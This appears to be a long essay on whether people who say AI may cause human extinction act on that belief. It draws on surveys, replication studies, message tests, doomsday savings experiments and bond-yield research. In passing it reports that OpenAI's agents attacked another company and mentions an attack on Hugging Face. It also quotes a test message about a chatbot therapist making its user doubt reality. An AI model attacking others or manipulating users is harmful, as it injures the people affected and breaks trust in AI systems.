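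Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. He and his colleagues noted that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, except in software engineering and manufacturing, which already use AI the most. This fits his explanation, although voters may also have learned from those industries how quickly AI can replace people. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, warned that voters may not have thought through the remedies. Many said they would support a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems, but some may have imagined $15,000 a year and others $50,000. People who tell pollsters they want a pause may disagree just as much about what it would involve.

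### A 5% risk and a 30% threshold

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people for numerical estimates of how likely extinction is, then tried to change those estimates to see whether people's priorities depended on them. They ran four studies in the United States and one in China between July 2022 and March 2024. They asked about extinction from any cause, often mentioning nuclear war, asteroids, AI and engineered pandemics as examples, so their results apply to AI only indirectly. The participants came from online survey panels, and the first American and Chinese samples had only 185 and 143 people.

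The median American in the first study gave human extinction a 5% chance within the next 100 years, close to the median of 6% in an earlier survey of 80 specialists. The American mean was 20.1%, because some people gave very high figures. The median in China was 15%, although the researchers had expected lower estimates there than in the United States. The difference between the countries was not statistically significant. About three-quarters of the participants in each country put the chance of extinction at 1% or more.

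These numbers are surprisingly high, and they may partly reflect how the researchers asked the question. In an earlier study, only 3.1% of participants estimated that humans would go extinct within 100 years. The two findings need not conflict, since someone who expects humanity to last another 10,000 years can still think there is a 5% chance that it won't survive this century. But some people may also have meant 5% loosely.

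The researchers then asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. In the American sample, 71.4% gave a figure above their own estimate of the likelihood of extinction, so by their own standard the risk was too low to make prevention the top priority.

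Yet 62.7% of the same sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. The two groups must overlap, with at least a third of the participants saying both that reducing the risk should already come first and that extinction was not yet likely enough for that. Because these participants contradicted themselves, one should be wary of treating either answer as a settled opinion.

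When participants in another study ranked eight social issues, extinction received less priority than it had when judged alone. On average, they ranked it below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. People can more easily call a problem the most important one when they don't have to compare it with others. There is a similar contrast between Quinnipiac's survey, in which 73% were concerned about human survival, and The Argument's, in which 6% named AI as a top issue.

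### Whether 30% is too high

A threshold of 30% looks far too high if only the number of deaths matters. Suppose someone would make saving a city of a million people the top priority only if its destruction were otherwise certain. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people, so by the same standard, a one in 8,000 chance of it (0.0125%) should be enough to make preventing it the top priority.

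This reasoning uses expected value, which is how bad an outcome is multiplied by how likely it is. Coleman and colleagues use it as a benchmark but note that other theories of rational choice exist. A required likelihood also doesn't account for how much society could reduce the risk, so it is hard to say what the right answer would be.

People who gave 5% and still put healthcare first may also have a good reason. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people over a century comes to 400 million expected deaths, or four million a year. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Someone who counts only deaths among people now alive, and thinks better healthcare would prevent a good share of those 60 million deaths, could reasonably put healthcare first.

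That defence is weaker for anyone who cares about future generations, as many participants said they did. The reasons they endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction would be bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to future people, and the pain of those who died. However, a quarter of the first American sample thought extinction within a century would be neither good nor bad, and 6.5% thought it would be good. Those views are enough to explain why these participants would give preventing extinction a low priority.

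In the first American study, 92.4% of participants said that humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated governments' ability to reduce it meaningfully at 5.78, and typical citizens' at 3.04. The low rating for citizens helps to explain why someone who accepts the risk does nothing about it herself, but not why she gives it a low priority for governments.

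### Changing the threshold

In January 2023 the researchers tried to lower people's required likelihoods and see whether their priorities changed too. They randomly divided 1,000 Americans into two groups. They first asked one group how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. They then asked both groups the same question about extinction. The researchers thought that people who had just considered a city would notice how much worse extinction was.

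The exercise lowered the median required likelihood for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. It also reduced the share of people whose required likelihood exceeded their own estimate from 75.1% to 62.7%. All participants then weighed extinction against healthcare, education, law and order, transport and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk). The average was 0.54 without the exercise and 0.64 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers concluded that people don't set their priorities mainly by comparing their estimate of extinction's likelihood with their required likelihood.

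The experiment was a weak test of that idea because the exercise brought only about 12% of participants past their own threshold. If each of them had moved a whole point towards extinction prevention and nobody else had moved, the group average would have risen by only 0.12. It actually rose by 0.10. The result therefore rules out a large effect on everyone's priorities, but some people may have changed theirs because extinction now met their threshold.

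### Teaching people to multiply

In a March 2023 study of another 568 Americans, the researchers taught some participants about expected value. The training took 10 to 15 minutes and showed why even an unlikely danger may deserve attention if it could kill enough people. In one example, a volcano would probably not erupt but could kill thousands if it did, so preparing was worth the cost. The training included three practice problems, and 85.4% of participants solved at least two. The researchers then told them to use what they had learned when answering questions about extinction.

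The training did not significantly change the required likelihood, which had a median of 20% with the training and 22% without it. Average priority scores were also nearly the same, at −0.69 with the training and −0.68 without it. But the training lowered people's median estimate of the likelihood of extinction from 12% to 5%. As a result, 77.0% of the trained group gave a required likelihood above their own estimate, compared with 60.9% of the rest. The researchers had expected the opposite.

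The fall in the estimates was unintended, but it provides another test. If people's priorities depended closely on how likely they thought a danger was, those who thought extinction less than half as likely should have cared less about preventing it, but they did not. However, the training might have had two effects that cancelled out, making extinction seem less likely while also persuading people that unlikely dangers matter.

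Coleman and colleagues suggest three possible reasons the training failed. People may not have known how to apply a lesson about volcanoes to extinction. They may already have been reasoning in roughly the way it taught, so it had nothing to add. Or their priorities may be relatively fixed, so asking them to reason from their other beliefs makes little difference.

The researchers' data count against a strong version of the last explanation. People who were not given the exercise in January scored 0.54, slightly favouring extinction prevention, while people who were not given the training in March scored −0.68, favouring current issues. Both groups were Americans from the same online panel and used the same scale. The gap between them is about twelve times the effect of the January exercise. Question order may explain the gap. In January, participants had just imagined a danger that would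 kill everyone in the world, and had not yet estimated how likely extinction was. In March, they gave their estimates first. Priorities that change this much with a survey's wording and order are not fixed, even if a short lesson in arithmetic doesn't change them.

The researchers also suggest reasons why a person's stated beliefs might not determine her priorities. She may think relieving suffering now is more urgent than protecting humanity's future. She may accept that the risk could be reduced, but expect only a tiny reduction or doubt that anyone can identify what would work. She may think extinction is inevitable and that reducing the risk this century would only postpone it. Or her stated beliefs may not be her real ones, as critics of polls also suspect.

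None of the studies measured how real extinction felt to people, so they can't show whether feeling it was real would have changed people's priorities. They also didn't separate AI from other causes, so a person who gives extinction a 5% chance may be thinking almost entirely of nuclear war, and may never have considered whether AI development should slow down. Coleman and colleagues suggest comparing questions about extinction in general with questions about a single cause.

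### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

People may also give extinction a low priority because they don't think it is much worse than other disasters. This would fit Schubert, Caviola and Faber's finding that most people think the first 80% of deaths are worse than the last 20%. Indifference to extinction doesn't explain the finding, since 78% of Americans in their research thought extinction would be bad.

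The researchers changed the question to find out what people were attending to. More people thought extinction was uniquely bad when the catastrophe befell an animal species instead of humans, or when it left people unable to have children instead of killing them. Both versions involved fewer human deaths, which supports Schubert's explanation that people think first of the deaths.

People also judged extinction to be much worse when told that humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future. Many people who oppose slowing AI down expect it to cure diseases and make everyone rich. By the participants' reasoning, the prospect of such a good future would make it even worse if AI killed everyone first.

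## Whether making the risk feel near changes what people support

If people do little about AI because the danger seems remote, they should want to do more once it seems close. Coleman and colleagues did not test this, because their exercises changed how people reasoned about extinction, not how near it felt. Other researchers have tried to make dangers feel closer, mostly with climate change and more recently with AI. But the theory that led many of them to expect results is itself in doubt.

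### A key in the lock

In 1998 Liberman and Trope tested whether distance makes people think more abstractly, as construal level theory holds. They asked 32 people to imagine everyday activities, such as locking a door, and to choose between a concrete description of each ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house"). People who imagined doing the activities next year chose the abstract description more often than people who imagined doing them tomorrow. The gap was large, at 0.92 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one imagining next year would give the more abstract answers about 74% of the time.

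Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated this experiment and a similar one about place in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025). They found no suitable earlier experiment on social relation or likelihood, so they adapted the same set-up to test those. 78 laboratories collected answers from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, with just under 3,000 people in each experiment. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. A positive number means that people thought more abstractly about the remote case, as the theory predicts.

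| Kind of distance | What people imagined | Original effect | Effect in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing everyday things tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | Living just outside their own city or outside a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social relation | A person like themselves or unlike themselves | None | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who had a 95% or a 5% chance of moving house | None | 0.03 |

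With an effect of 0.08, the person thinking about next year would give the more abstract answers about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect was no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers left out people who had misremembered their instructions. The effects of place and likelihood were indistinguishable from zero even with those people included.

The effect of social relation was the opposite of the expected one, since people described the actions of someone like themselves more abstractly. But the abstract descriptions also sound more flattering, and people seem to have favoured the person who resembled them. When the researchers allowed for this, the effect disappeared.

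The participants did notice the distance. When the researchers asked how remote each case felt, people from the other experiments rated next year as clearly more distant than tomorrow, and a 5% chance as much more distant than a 95% chance. So an event could seem remote to people without their thinking about it any more abstractly.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the link between distance and abstract thinking is weak or non-existent, at least when measured this way. They suspect that earlier experiments were far too small. Half had 70 participants or fewer, and it would take nearly 5,000 to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. Small experiments find large effects mainly by luck, and journals are more likely to publish the ones that do. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference summary, reports that another team repeated 20 randomly chosen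 studies of the theory with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

The theory may still hold in cases that Calderon and colleagues did not test. Their questionnaire measures only whether people think about why they do something or how they do it. They asked about painting a room and brushing teeth, and nothing they mentioned was further away than next year. They also did not test whether distance affects decisions.

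For AI, the replication mainly weakens Hanson's account of near and far thinking, which he drew from the theory. It does not undermine Carlsmith's complaint that he could not picture an AI catastrophe, since that need not depend on when the catastrophe is expected. Nobody has seen one, so someone who moves her forecast from 2060 to 2028 may still be unable to picture it.

### Climate change close to home

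Many climate campaigners assume that people are less likely to act on a danger that seems remote, and guides for scientists and officials recommend talking about local floods and heat. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the research in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and found little evidence for this assumption. In opinion polls, most people already say that climate change is happening now and close by. People who see it as more distant do not necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer does not reliably lead people to do more.

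The environmental magazine Grist describes 30 studies in which researchers presented climate change as pressing and local, then tested whether this led people to support climate policies, give money or cut down on things like driving. More than 80% of the studies found no evidence that it did, though some of these may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Only 6% of the guides that recommend the approach mention that solid evidence for it is lacking.

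In a 1997 Gallup poll, 48% of people thought global warming had already begun. In a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, nearly 70% said climate change posed a concerning risk to their own country within 20 years.

The belief that people see climate change as distant spread partly through misreadings of one paper. "The Psychological Distance of Climate Change" (2011) reported a survey of people in the United Kingdom. More than half of the respondents expected to see the effects where they lived, and fewer thought that climate change would mainly affect developing countries. Other writers have cited the paper more than 1,300 times, often as if it had found that people think the problem is far away. Its title may have contributed to the misreading, since anyone who read only the title would assume that was the finding.

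Van Valkengoed told Grist that repeating this mistake could do harm, because people who hear that everyone else thinks climate change is remote may be less likely to act themselves. This would be another case of pluralistic ignorance. Norgaard's Norwegian town also fits the social explanation better than the emotional one, since residents did not talk about the problem even though it was very near to them.

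Not everyone accepts the review's conclusion. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that reducing distance works. That study compared 11 ways of changing people's minds, using 59,440 participants in 63 countries. An approach that made climate change seem closer did most to strengthen the belief that it threatens society, but a different approach did most for policy support. *Enhancing climate resilience* counts that one as reducing distance too, because it encouraged people to feel connected to other generations.

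The best of 11 approaches may still have only a small effect. If feeling connected to one's descendants counts as nearness, then almost anything that makes people care more about a problem could count too, which would make the claim hard to test. The tournament is better evidence that belief and policy support respond to different things.

Adrian Brügger and colleagues found that nearness affects what people base their decisions on. It may do this without changing how many people decide to act. If this holds for AI, someone considering a halt in 2040 might go by her general opinion of technology, while someone considering a halt next month might go by her fears and what she would lose. Support for a halt could then stay level as the date approached, even though different people supported it.

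The climate research cannot settle the question for AI, because most people already feel that climate change is near, so the experiments had little distance to remove. Americans in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey saw extinction from AI as further off, so making it feel closer might change more people's minds.

### Writing oneself into the story

Experiments on less familiar dangers can show what happens when the danger feels more distant to people at first. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Americans write a story about their own lives with the help of an AI system. The system first asked about their circumstances, then suggested the next few words whenever they paused. In the first experiment, 1,007 people wrote about having to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut funding for medical training. In the second, 894 people wrote about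 a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives.

Some participants instead read a ready-made story on the same general subject, such as one about a new therapy curing a girl's cancer. Others used the system to write about something unrelated, like meeting a celebrity. Everyone then said how close the issue felt and what they thought the government should do.

Writing about oneself made both issues feel closer than reading did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. But it raised support for spending on science by only 0.16, compared with 0.54 for protecting satellites. Compared with unrelated writing, it raised closeness by 0.80 for science funding and 0.90 for satellites. Support rose by 0.67 for protecting satellites and by 0.10 for spending on science, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

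If remoteness were the main obstacle to support, equal gains in closeness should have produced roughly equal gains in support. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected views on science funding to shift less because the issue is more divisive. They also asked more detailed policy questions in the second experiment, which may explain part of the difference. On science funding, people who said they knew little about the subject became more supportive, but the rest hardly changed their views.

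These results give the emotional explanation some support, because a story about one's own life changed opinions more than a story about somebody else. But participants who wrote about their own lives may also have learned something. For example, a commuter who works out that her route planner depends on satellites gains a reason to protect them, as well as a feeling about them. The researchers did not vary closeness separately from information, so they could not tell which of the two changed people's opinions. They measured policy support, including whether people said they would oppose budget cuts, but did not require anyone to act on it.

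It is hard to say whether AI now resembles satellites or science funding. Few Americans had firm opinions about AI and extinction in 2023. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked another company, Coxon's warning has reached a huge audience, and President Trump has taken a side. People who have made up their minds may be harder to persuade, even if the danger feels close.

### Five headlines about extinction

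Experiments about AI have mostly used weaker methods of persuasion and measured opinions of the risk. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about problems AI already causes. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom.

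In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, some participants read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines as if for the New York Times.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. When people in the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which could be due to chance given how many comparisons the researchers made. The researchers found no consistent sign that these headlines made people take present harms less seriously.

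These are measures of belief. The original question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, which combines what AI could do with what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and how significant the impact would be. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes, but none of the three main questions asked how worried people were.

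People rated existential outcomes as less likely within ten years than present harms. That is enough to explain why they might attend to present harms first, without any bias about distance. It is harder to explain why they gave the two roughly equal ratings for impact. The ten-point scale may have left no room to rate extinction above a serious problem like mass unemployment. Or some people may have read the words without thinking about what they meant, as Carlsmith would expect.

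In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies and gave people a petition to sign, which would have been a small test of whether they would act. But the article reports only how people judged the risks and benefits. It therefore shows that five headlines can make people take the danger slightly more seriously, but not whether those people then wanted anything done about it.

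### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking about action in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to do something like sign a petition or write to their representative. They work for advocacy and policy groups, including the Seismic Foundation, and want to build public pressure for rules on AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

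Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. The 1983 film *The Day After* changed opinion about nuclear war, but the researchers argue that its audience knew what Hiroshima looked like and included many people who had lived through the bombing of cities.

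They did not test any of these reasons, and Hoes and Gilardi's results count somewhat against the first. If people rejected any message that reminded them of death, headlines about extinction should not have made them rate the danger higher. A more ordinary explanation is that people think job loss is more likely than extinction. Near harms are usually also the likely ones, so we cannot tell from the ranking which quality people were responding to. Someone who doubts the danger, or doubts that a letter to Congress would reduce it, would also choose the message about jobs.

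Choosing between messages doesn't measure whether people support a policy or would take action. The method only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would persuade. With three messages per theme, one unpopular sentence can also pull a theme's average down sharply. This happened with mental health, where people disliked a line in which a chatbot therapist makes its user doubt what is real. The fieldwork took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed the ranking.

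People in the focus groups cared a great deal about losing their own jobs, but they rarely saw it as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. This complicates the advice to talk about jobs. The danger was near, personal and easy to picture, yet it did not lead people to ask the government for anything. They may have thought the government could do little about it, or never heard anyone around them treat it as a voting issue. Making the danger feel closer would not solve either problem.

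### An evening at Harvard

All of these experiments gave people a few minutes with the subject. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended an hour-long event at Harvard where Nate Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the argument with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

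They chose from a set of ranges to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from "40–60%" to "60–80%", or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because the median could only move by a whole range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

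The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them already gave catastrophe a roughly even chance or more. No comparison group heard a different talk. Soares gave the talk and wrote the study with Kestin, so he was measuring his own success. Some people may have given higher answers the second time because they felt he expected it.

Those who had heard least about the arguments beforehand were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This looks more like people learning an argument than coming to feel something they already believed, because people who already knew the arguments well should have had the most room for that change in feeling.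 But nobody asked participants how real the danger felt, and some may have felt it strongly before they arrived.

Most of the survey measured belief. The question closest to policy was whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Agreement rose from 93% before the talk to 96% afterwards, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. By the end of the evening, the typical respondent thought humanity would probably lose everything if AI companies continued unimpeded. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether people wanted the government to stop those companies, or what they would give up to see it happen.

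## Whether people act on the belief when their own money and plans are at stake

Suppose someone left the Harvard event convinced that AI would probably end humanity, but never wrote to a politician about it. She might still have meant what she said in the survey. If a year of campaigning in the evenings would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would raise her own chance of survival by the same amount, which is hardly worth a single evening. If enough other people campaign, she will survive without helping, and if they don't, her letters will almost certainly not save her. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Because of it, a selfish person who is certain of doom has almost as little reason to campaign as one who has never heard of the risk.

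Someone who cares about everybody has reason to act politically even if she is very unlikely to make a difference, because a one in a billion chance of saving eight billion people is worth eight lives on average. A person who does nothing political may be selfish, or may think her chance is even smaller. So her inaction is weak evidence that she doesn't believe in the risk.

### How much a believer should change

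Saving is a clearer test because the incentive doesn't depend on what other people do. A pension is worth nothing to someone who dies before spending it, so people who expect to die sooner should spend more now.

People do seem to save and invest according to how long they expect to live. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, collect several examples. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had underestimated how long they would live put more money into farming and livestock after researchers corrected them. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The prospect of extinction should affect saving more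 than the prospect of one's own death, since a dying parent may still save for her children.

But a small risk calls for only a small change. Take Dorota, the bookkeeper who gives extinction a 5% chance by 2060. Suppose that she has 100 units of money to divide between her working life and her retirement, that she earns no interest, and that the catastrophe, if it comes, comes just as she retires. Let *s* be the chance that it doesn't come. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount to her wellbeing. On that assumption, her best plan is to save

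100 × *s* / (1 + *s*)

If she were sure of surviving, she would save 50. At her 5% risk she should save 48.7, and at a 10% risk 47.4, differences too small to notice in her bank statements. At a 50% risk she should save only 33, which might be noticeable. So paying into a pension as usual is odd for someone who thinks doom is more likely than not, but hardly odd for someone who puts the risk at 10%, the median answer researchers gave AI Impacts.

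### Five dollars now or five hundred later

When people say that oil is about to run out, economists like to challenge them to buy oil futures, which would make them rich if they were right. Few do, and Econlib (2013) infers that many prophets of doom "don't even believe themselves deep down". Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but someone who believes it will should be willing to take a little money now instead of much more after the predicted date.

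Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, announced that on 21 May 2011 God would take the saved to heaven and leave everyone else to five months of chaos before destroying the world. If he was right, his followers would have no use for money after that day, whether or not they were saved. To test whether they acted on this belief, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered followers outside his Bible study that May a choice between $5 on the spot and a larger sum in four weeks (*The Economics of Faith*, 2012; published in a journal in 2016).

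Each volunteer saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount she would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether her choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew a ball from a bag. If she had circled the amount on it, she got a post-dated cheque for that sum. Otherwise, she got a $5 cheque she could cash at once. Under these rules, nobody could gain by lying about the smallest later payment she would accept.

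For comparison, the researchers made the same offer to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return and judge the world, but believe nobody can know the date. The 29 Adventists behaved much as people do in laboratory studies of patience. Half would wait four weeks for $7 or less. Of Camping's 23 followers, 22 turned down every amount below $500, and the other would wait for no less than $200.

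These choices imply a very strong belief. An Adventist who accepts $7 in four weeks instead of $5 now values each later dollar at about 71 cents. If Camping's followers were equally patient, and thought the world had a probability *p* of carrying on, a later $500 would be worth 0.71 × *p* × $500 to them. Someone who preferred $5 now must have thought *p* was at most 1.4%, which means she was at least 98.6% sure the world would end. In a questionnaire after the choice, most followers said they were certain, which matched what they had just chosen in private, with nobody to impress. Several also told the researchers they were making decisions such as spending their savings or winding down a business.

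For some volunteers the choice had a 50% chance of counting, so anyone who insisted on the $5 gave up about $37 on average. For others the chance was 6%, and the average loss was less than $5. The followers chose the same way in both cases, but with so few people, only a large difference would have been visible.

About half of those asked dropped out after reading the consent form. Some of the others refused because the study seemed too much like gambling or working on the Sabbath, so it may have missed some of the most devout. Ethics rules also limited the prizes, so nobody knows what the followers would have done with $500,000 at stake.

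The Adventists are a closer match for people who accept the risk from AI. On average they gave Judgment Day about a 40% chance of coming in their lifetime, and they asked for ordinary sums. This is consistent, because a 40% risk spread over 40 years is about 0.1% a month, which should raise the $7 an Adventist would accept by less than a cent. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, taken as 10%, gives a similar monthly risk. Offered the same choice, he should also ask for an ordinary sum, and an observer might wrongly conclude that he didn't mean what he said. Camping's followers stood out because they were certain and the date was only days away.

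### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

The fear of nuclear war in the 1980s falls between certainty about next week and a 10% chance some day. According to Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1992), 52% of Americans told Gallup at the end of 1983 that there was at least an even chance of a world war within ten years. By 1989, 29% thought so. A world war need not be nuclear, and when researchers asked about nuclear war, the average person thought it fairly unlikely within ten years. People gave it a higher chance over a lifetime, on average one in three in a Pittsburgh survey and one in two in a Chicago survey.

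Campaigners wondered why so few people who held these beliefs joined them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Scared stiff* (1986) argued that the campaigners' own graphic warnings had numbed people, and recommended appealing to more positive emotions. The psychologist Susan Fiske was more cautious. Her review *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987) warned psychologists against assuming that people should treat nuclear war differently from other political issues, and warned activists that they might be overestimating how many people shared their views. Most people do little about most political issues, including those that aren't too frightening to think about. Anyone who explains inaction on nuclear war by numbness therefore needs to show that people did less about it than about other issues.

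The free-rider problem explains the inaction without assuming that people were numb, and it implies that the same people might still have changed their private plans. The economist Joel Slemrod looked for such changes in how much people saved. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) proposed that a greater threat makes people expect a shorter future, so they are less willing to put off spending. In an earlier version, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), all his tests on American data pointed that way, though he did not consider them conclusive.

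He and Bruce Russett then used telephone surveys from April and October 1990, which asked the same people about their fears and their finances. Those who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, even after Russett and Slemrod allowed for many differences in income, background and personality. (The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues says that fear went with higher saving, apparently by mistake.)

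*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compares 20 rich countries from 1981 to 1984. It estimates that private saving falls by 4.1 percentage points when the share of people who think a world war is likely rises by 10%. An effect this large is hard to believe. Even if the 10% means 10 percentage points, the newly frightened tenth of the population would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income to produce that fall on their own. Perhaps everyone in the countries with lower saving was somewhat more afraid, or those countries differed in some other way that affected saving.

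The 1990 surveys are the better evidence because they compare individuals. They suggest that some people who feared nuclear war acted on that fear by saving less, which campaigners would not have seen. But people who worry about war may also find it hard to save for other reasons, and a survey cannot fully separate these explanations.

### What a risk of extinction does to interest rates

If fear of AI led most people to save less, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore proposed inferring market expectations about AI from real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

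Their argument starts from a person deciding whether to put aside a little more money this year. Doing so costs her *u′*(*c*₀), the satisfaction that the last bit of spending would bring her now. Next year she gets the money back with interest at the rate *r*, and each unit brings her *u′*(*c*₁). But she can enjoy it only if humanity survives the year. If the annual risk of extinction is *h*, that has a chance of 1 − *h*. She also values next year slightly less than this one, by a factor *β*. At her best plan the cost and the benefit of saving a little more are equal:

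*u′*(*c*₀) = *β* × (1 − *h*) × (1 + *r*) × *u′*(*c*₁)

If she expects to spend the same amount in both years, the two *u′* terms cancel, which leaves

1 + *r* = 1 / [*β* × (1 − *h*)]

Let *β* be 0.99. Without any risk of extinction, she needs an interest rate of about 1% to be content with her plan. With a 1% annual risk, she needs about 2%. Each percentage point of annual extinction risk therefore adds about one point to the interest rate she needs.

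Economic growth has a similar effect, because people who expect to be richer next year have less reason to save. For small numbers the full rule is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *g*/*σ*

where *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the growth of spending, and *σ* measures how readily people shift spending from one year to another. With *ρ* and *g* at 1% and *σ* at 1, the rate is 2% without extinction risk and 3% with a 1% annual risk. If AI raised growth to 30% a year without killing anyone, the rate would be 31%.

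When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in 2023, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either AI would probably not transform the world within that time, for good or ill, or the markets were badly wrong. Halperin discussed why the growth that Silicon Valley expected had still not shown up in interest rates in a Mercatus Center podcast recorded in March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

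The rule tests strong beliefs much better than weak ones. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk within a decade is about 1% a year, so if investors agreed with it, long-term rates should be about a percentage point higher than otherwise. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied a risk of less than 0.1% a year, and for a catastrophe milder than extinction. That risk would raise rates by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would be too little to distinguish from the effects of ageing populations and longer retirements.

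Interest rates also depend on everyone with money to lend, so a convinced minority could act fully on its belief without changing them. Low rates are evidence about what investors as a whole believe, but they are little evidence about whether those who accept the risk act on it.

Some people who expect AI to transform the economy may even save more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, considers a future in which AI does the work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. If each household's share depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, people have a reason to save more before then. An AI researcher with a large pension fund may therefore be preparing for AI to take her job rather than for an ordinary future.

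The link between growth and interest rates has other weak points. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing. Chow and colleagues concede that if AI keeps producing new things worth buying, people may value extra money as much as before, however rich they become, in which case they would have no reason to save less. But in every model they examined, the prospect of extinction raises rates as long as someone in the market expects it.

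### Bond yields when new models appear

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, the economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked instead at how rates changed when investors learned something about AI. Their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studies the yields on US government bonds, meaning the annual returns buyers get. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

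Long-term bond yields fell around the release dates of AI models. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields were still lower six weeks after release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before release, perhaps because outside testers sometimes had early access to the models.

Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi also drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real release dates. For ten-year bonds, random dates produced a change as extreme as the one around the real releases less than 1% of the time when they measured from 15 trading days before each date to 15 days after, and about 4% of the time when they measured over 30 days on each side. After they corrected for having tested many bonds at once, only the result for the shorter period was still significant.

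They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, whose users forecast when the first general AI system will arrive. The forecast date moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of about 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress.

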